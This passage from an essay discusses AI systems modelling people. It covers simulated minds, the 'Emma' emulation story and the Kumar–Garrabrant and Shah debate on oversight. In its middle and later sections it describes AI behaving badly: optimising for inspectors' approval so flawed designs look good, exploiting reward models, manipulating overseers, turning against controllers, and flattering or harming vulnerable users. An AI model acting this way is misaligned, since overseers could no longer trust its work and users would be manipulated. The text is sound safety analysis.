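An AI can often predict people accurately without the detailed simulations that the arguments above assume it needs. To decide whether to send check-in messages, it needs to know how many people they help, say 10 in 100. It can get this figure from a table of results, without creating anything that could suffer. Even when the AI has to predict one person, it can consider many possibilities together. For example, it can know that Ana drinks coffee on 75% of mornings without imagining any particular morning. These shortcuts also take less computation, so an AI that could simulate a mind would often have a reason not to.

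Yudkowsky had heard a version of this reply and thought it would be very convenient if true, but he objected that nobody knows whether it is. A model that leaves some of a person's thoughts vague may still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious.

One of his readers suggested a compromise, in which the AI may reason about a forbidden model but not run it. We don't need to simulate Ana being tortured to work out that she would hate it. But this helps least when we don't know how someone would react.

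Today's digital twins can predict many survey answers without simulating anyone's brain, which is some evidence that shortcuts can work. But they have been much worse at predicting how a particular person will react to something new. Better shortcuts may fix this, or good predictions of this kind may require something closer to a simulation of the person's thinking. If such a simulation is needed, the models best able to replace experiments on people would also be the most likely to need protection from being experimented on.

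### Emma

The philosophers Bradley and Saad consider what could happen if developers did create such a mind. In their story, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company has to make sure she is safe before releasing her. It makes her believe she has escaped, to see whether she would turn against people, and puts her through betrayal, social exclusion and bereavement to see whether her values survive. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. One stage of the testing takes almost two years for the company and about ten million years for Emma.

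Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which the company wrongs Emma, including deceiving, confining and destroying her. Asking for her consent wouldn't solve the problem, because consent has to be informed and many of the tests work only if she doesn't know about them. The Zurich researchers likewise argued that their study would work only if the Reddit users they misled didn't know about it. The company could train Emma to agree, but she wouldn't have consented to the training.

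Compensating Emma with pleasant experiences doesn't seem to be enough either. Bradley and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. The company has also deleted many earlier versions of Emma, and treating a later version well can't compensate them.

The argument applies even if we aren't certain that Emma has feelings. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. Even at 1%, ten million years of testing would amount to an expected 100,000 years of testing on a person.

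Their argument is about making AI systems safe, but it also applies to emulations that replace human subjects. They mention a 2024 study in which researchers used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. The researchers remarked in passing that virtual experiments, unlike those on patients, have no limits. Few people would worry about such a crude simulation, but the remark becomes harder to defend as simulations get closer to a whole brain.

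Making the system less like a human mind reduces the chance that it can suffer in familiar ways. But Bradley and Saad point out that this also raises the chance that we would overlook a kind of suffering we can't imagine. Designers have less freedom to make this change in a system meant to predict people, since its accuracy may depend on resembling them in some respects.

One of several tentative policy proposals is a tax that depends on how many signs of moral status a system shows and how badly its users would be treating it if it had that status. Under this tax, putting a detailed model of Ben through a bereavement would cost more than having it go shopping.

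### The case for AI without human models

Developers could avoid many of these problems by building AI that doesn't model people at all. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into this approach. They gave mindcrime as one reason, but they were more concerned about whether people could still check and control a very capable AI.

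One thought experiment involves an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, where its designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. Whether the developers should trust the AI with the real city depends partly on what information it has about them. If it has information only about transport, it cannot optimise for their approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also predicts what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good.

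Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs, half of them good, and inspectors approve the ones that look good to them:

| | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't model the inspectors | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| The AI models what the inspectors like | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50% |

In the second row, the inspectors do no better than chance. These figures are invented, but chatbots that learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes show how the second row could arise. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exam papers instead of the subject. The higher the student's score, the less reliably it measures their knowledge of the subject.

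Removing the human model only partly solves the problem. If the inspectors reject a design, the developers will change the AI and try again, and they may stop at a version whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because developers try far fewer versions than an AI does when it searches for a design.

Inspectors can also look for measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For a transport system, they could calculate travel times and count breakdowns. Such measures are much harder to find for a chatbot that comforts people.

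Knowledge about people can also make malfunctions worse. If a programming error makes a puzzle-solving AI try to solve puzzles as badly as possible, the AI is merely useless. The same error in an AI that knows what people value would make it aim for whatever they hate most.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training a language model on people's ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

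Kumar and Garrabrant also think modelling people is very close to manipulating them. An AI that predicts how its overseers will react to each plan needs only a small change to start choosing plans for the reactions they get. It could use the same knowledge to predict which mistakes its overseers are likely to make. Other people might also exploit an AI's concern for human values by threatening to harm what it cares about unless it does what they want.

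However, an AI that doesn't know what people value might harm them badly without malfunctioning, because its goal gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

### Usefulness and oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to do without human models. An AI that proves theorems may not need to know about people, but somebody still has to turn the theorems into something that improves people's lives. People also leave a lot unsaid when they describe a task, and an AI with no model of them can't fill in the gaps. Even the AI in the transport example has to know where people want to go. More subtly, a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote them. Systems that model people may also be better at many jobs. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people, and should do it very well if they do it at all.

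Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who worked at DeepMind, thought that leaving out human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can rule out half of the remaining ways an AI could behave, so 20 such facts leave only about one in a million. The most useful systems will be those that learn and correctly interpret the most such facts. But a system that knows that much about what people want already has a model of them, whether or not its developers meant to build one. Shah therefore thought that avoiding human models would matter mainly in unusual circumstances, for example if governments everywhere agreed to hold back the most useful systems.

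By the time he and Garrabrant discussed the question in 2021, Garrabrant's main concern had become whether researchers could check what an AI was thinking about. He thought that with 20 years of work they might learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling an AI that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Inspectors have a much easier job if the AI isn't supposed to think about people at all, because they only have to check whether it is doing so.

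But human oversight also teaches an AI about people. The AI learns little about its overseers if they judge only its results, such as whether it predicted a protein's shape correctly. If they also judge how it reached those results, it learns which ways of thinking they approve of. Shah guessed that feedback on a physics system's reasoning might multiply its information about people by ten, a number he admitted he had made up. For a marketing system, such feedback might add only 1%, because marketing already requires so much knowledge of people.

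Developers may therefore have to choose between an AI that knows little about people and an AI whose reasoning people have helped to shape. Shah preferred the second. He agreed that an AI limited to science would be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. But he thought a far more capable one might seek more resources, quickly learn about the people who controlled them, and turn against those people, without ever having been taught to help anyone. He roughly guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant agreed that his own approach was unlikely to work, but he was pessimistic about every approach, so he wanted researchers to study this one too.

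The two agreed that some jobs need much less knowledge of people than others, and Shah favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This would avoid many experiments on people, because an AI that designs batteries has little reason to run any. It would also leave most personal needs for someone else to meet. For example, an AI without human models could make a hearing aid battery last longer, but it couldn't tell whether a lonely person who wears the hearing aid would like a message.

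### Systems that learn from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds, because a system trained on human text and video seemed much more likely to develop models of people. Since then, the leading AI systems have instead learned from human text and from people's judgements of their answers.

These systems can often work out what people believe, want or intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports that leading language models sometimes do better than people on tests of it, such as recognising irony or a social blunder, but that small changes to the prompt or the training can greatly affect the results. In a study it cites, by van Duijn and colleagues (2023), models did better after being trained to follow instructions. The researchers suspected that this training rewards models for taking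 the other person into account, which would make it an example of human feedback teaching a system about people.

The same paper makes theory of mind one condition for an AI to count as a person. On that view, a system that gets better at modelling people comes a little closer to being a person. This route to mindcrime differs from Yudkowsky's because the mind at risk is the AI's own, not a model inside it.

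It isn't clear how much of this ability comes from the original text and how much from later training. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that an earlier comparison couldn't separate the effect of later training from differences in the models' size and design. It suggests testing which kinds of text improve theory of mind. A developer who wanted a model with less insight into people could also use the results to decide which text to leave out.

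Some researchers are instead trying to make models better at reasoning about what people believe. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on stories, conversations and other material about people's beliefs. The models improved, including at harder questions about what one person thinks another thinks, provided the training questions couldn't be answered with a simple trick.

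Removing a system's ability to model people in detail might not stop it from manipulating them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), which reports research with human participants, concludes that models can persuade without planning theory of mind, which roughly means using an understanding of someone's beliefs and wishes to plan how to change their mind. A chatbot trained on ratings could likewise learn that a certain kind of flattery works without representing why people like it.

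A more modest measure would be to limit what a chatbot knows about the person it is talking to. The chatbot that gave harmful advice only to susceptible simulated users recognised them from descriptions of their character. Without such descriptions, a chatbot would have to pick up the same clues from the conversation, which would take longer and might not always work. But if the limit kept a chatbot from recognising vulnerable users, it would also keep it from taking extra care with them.
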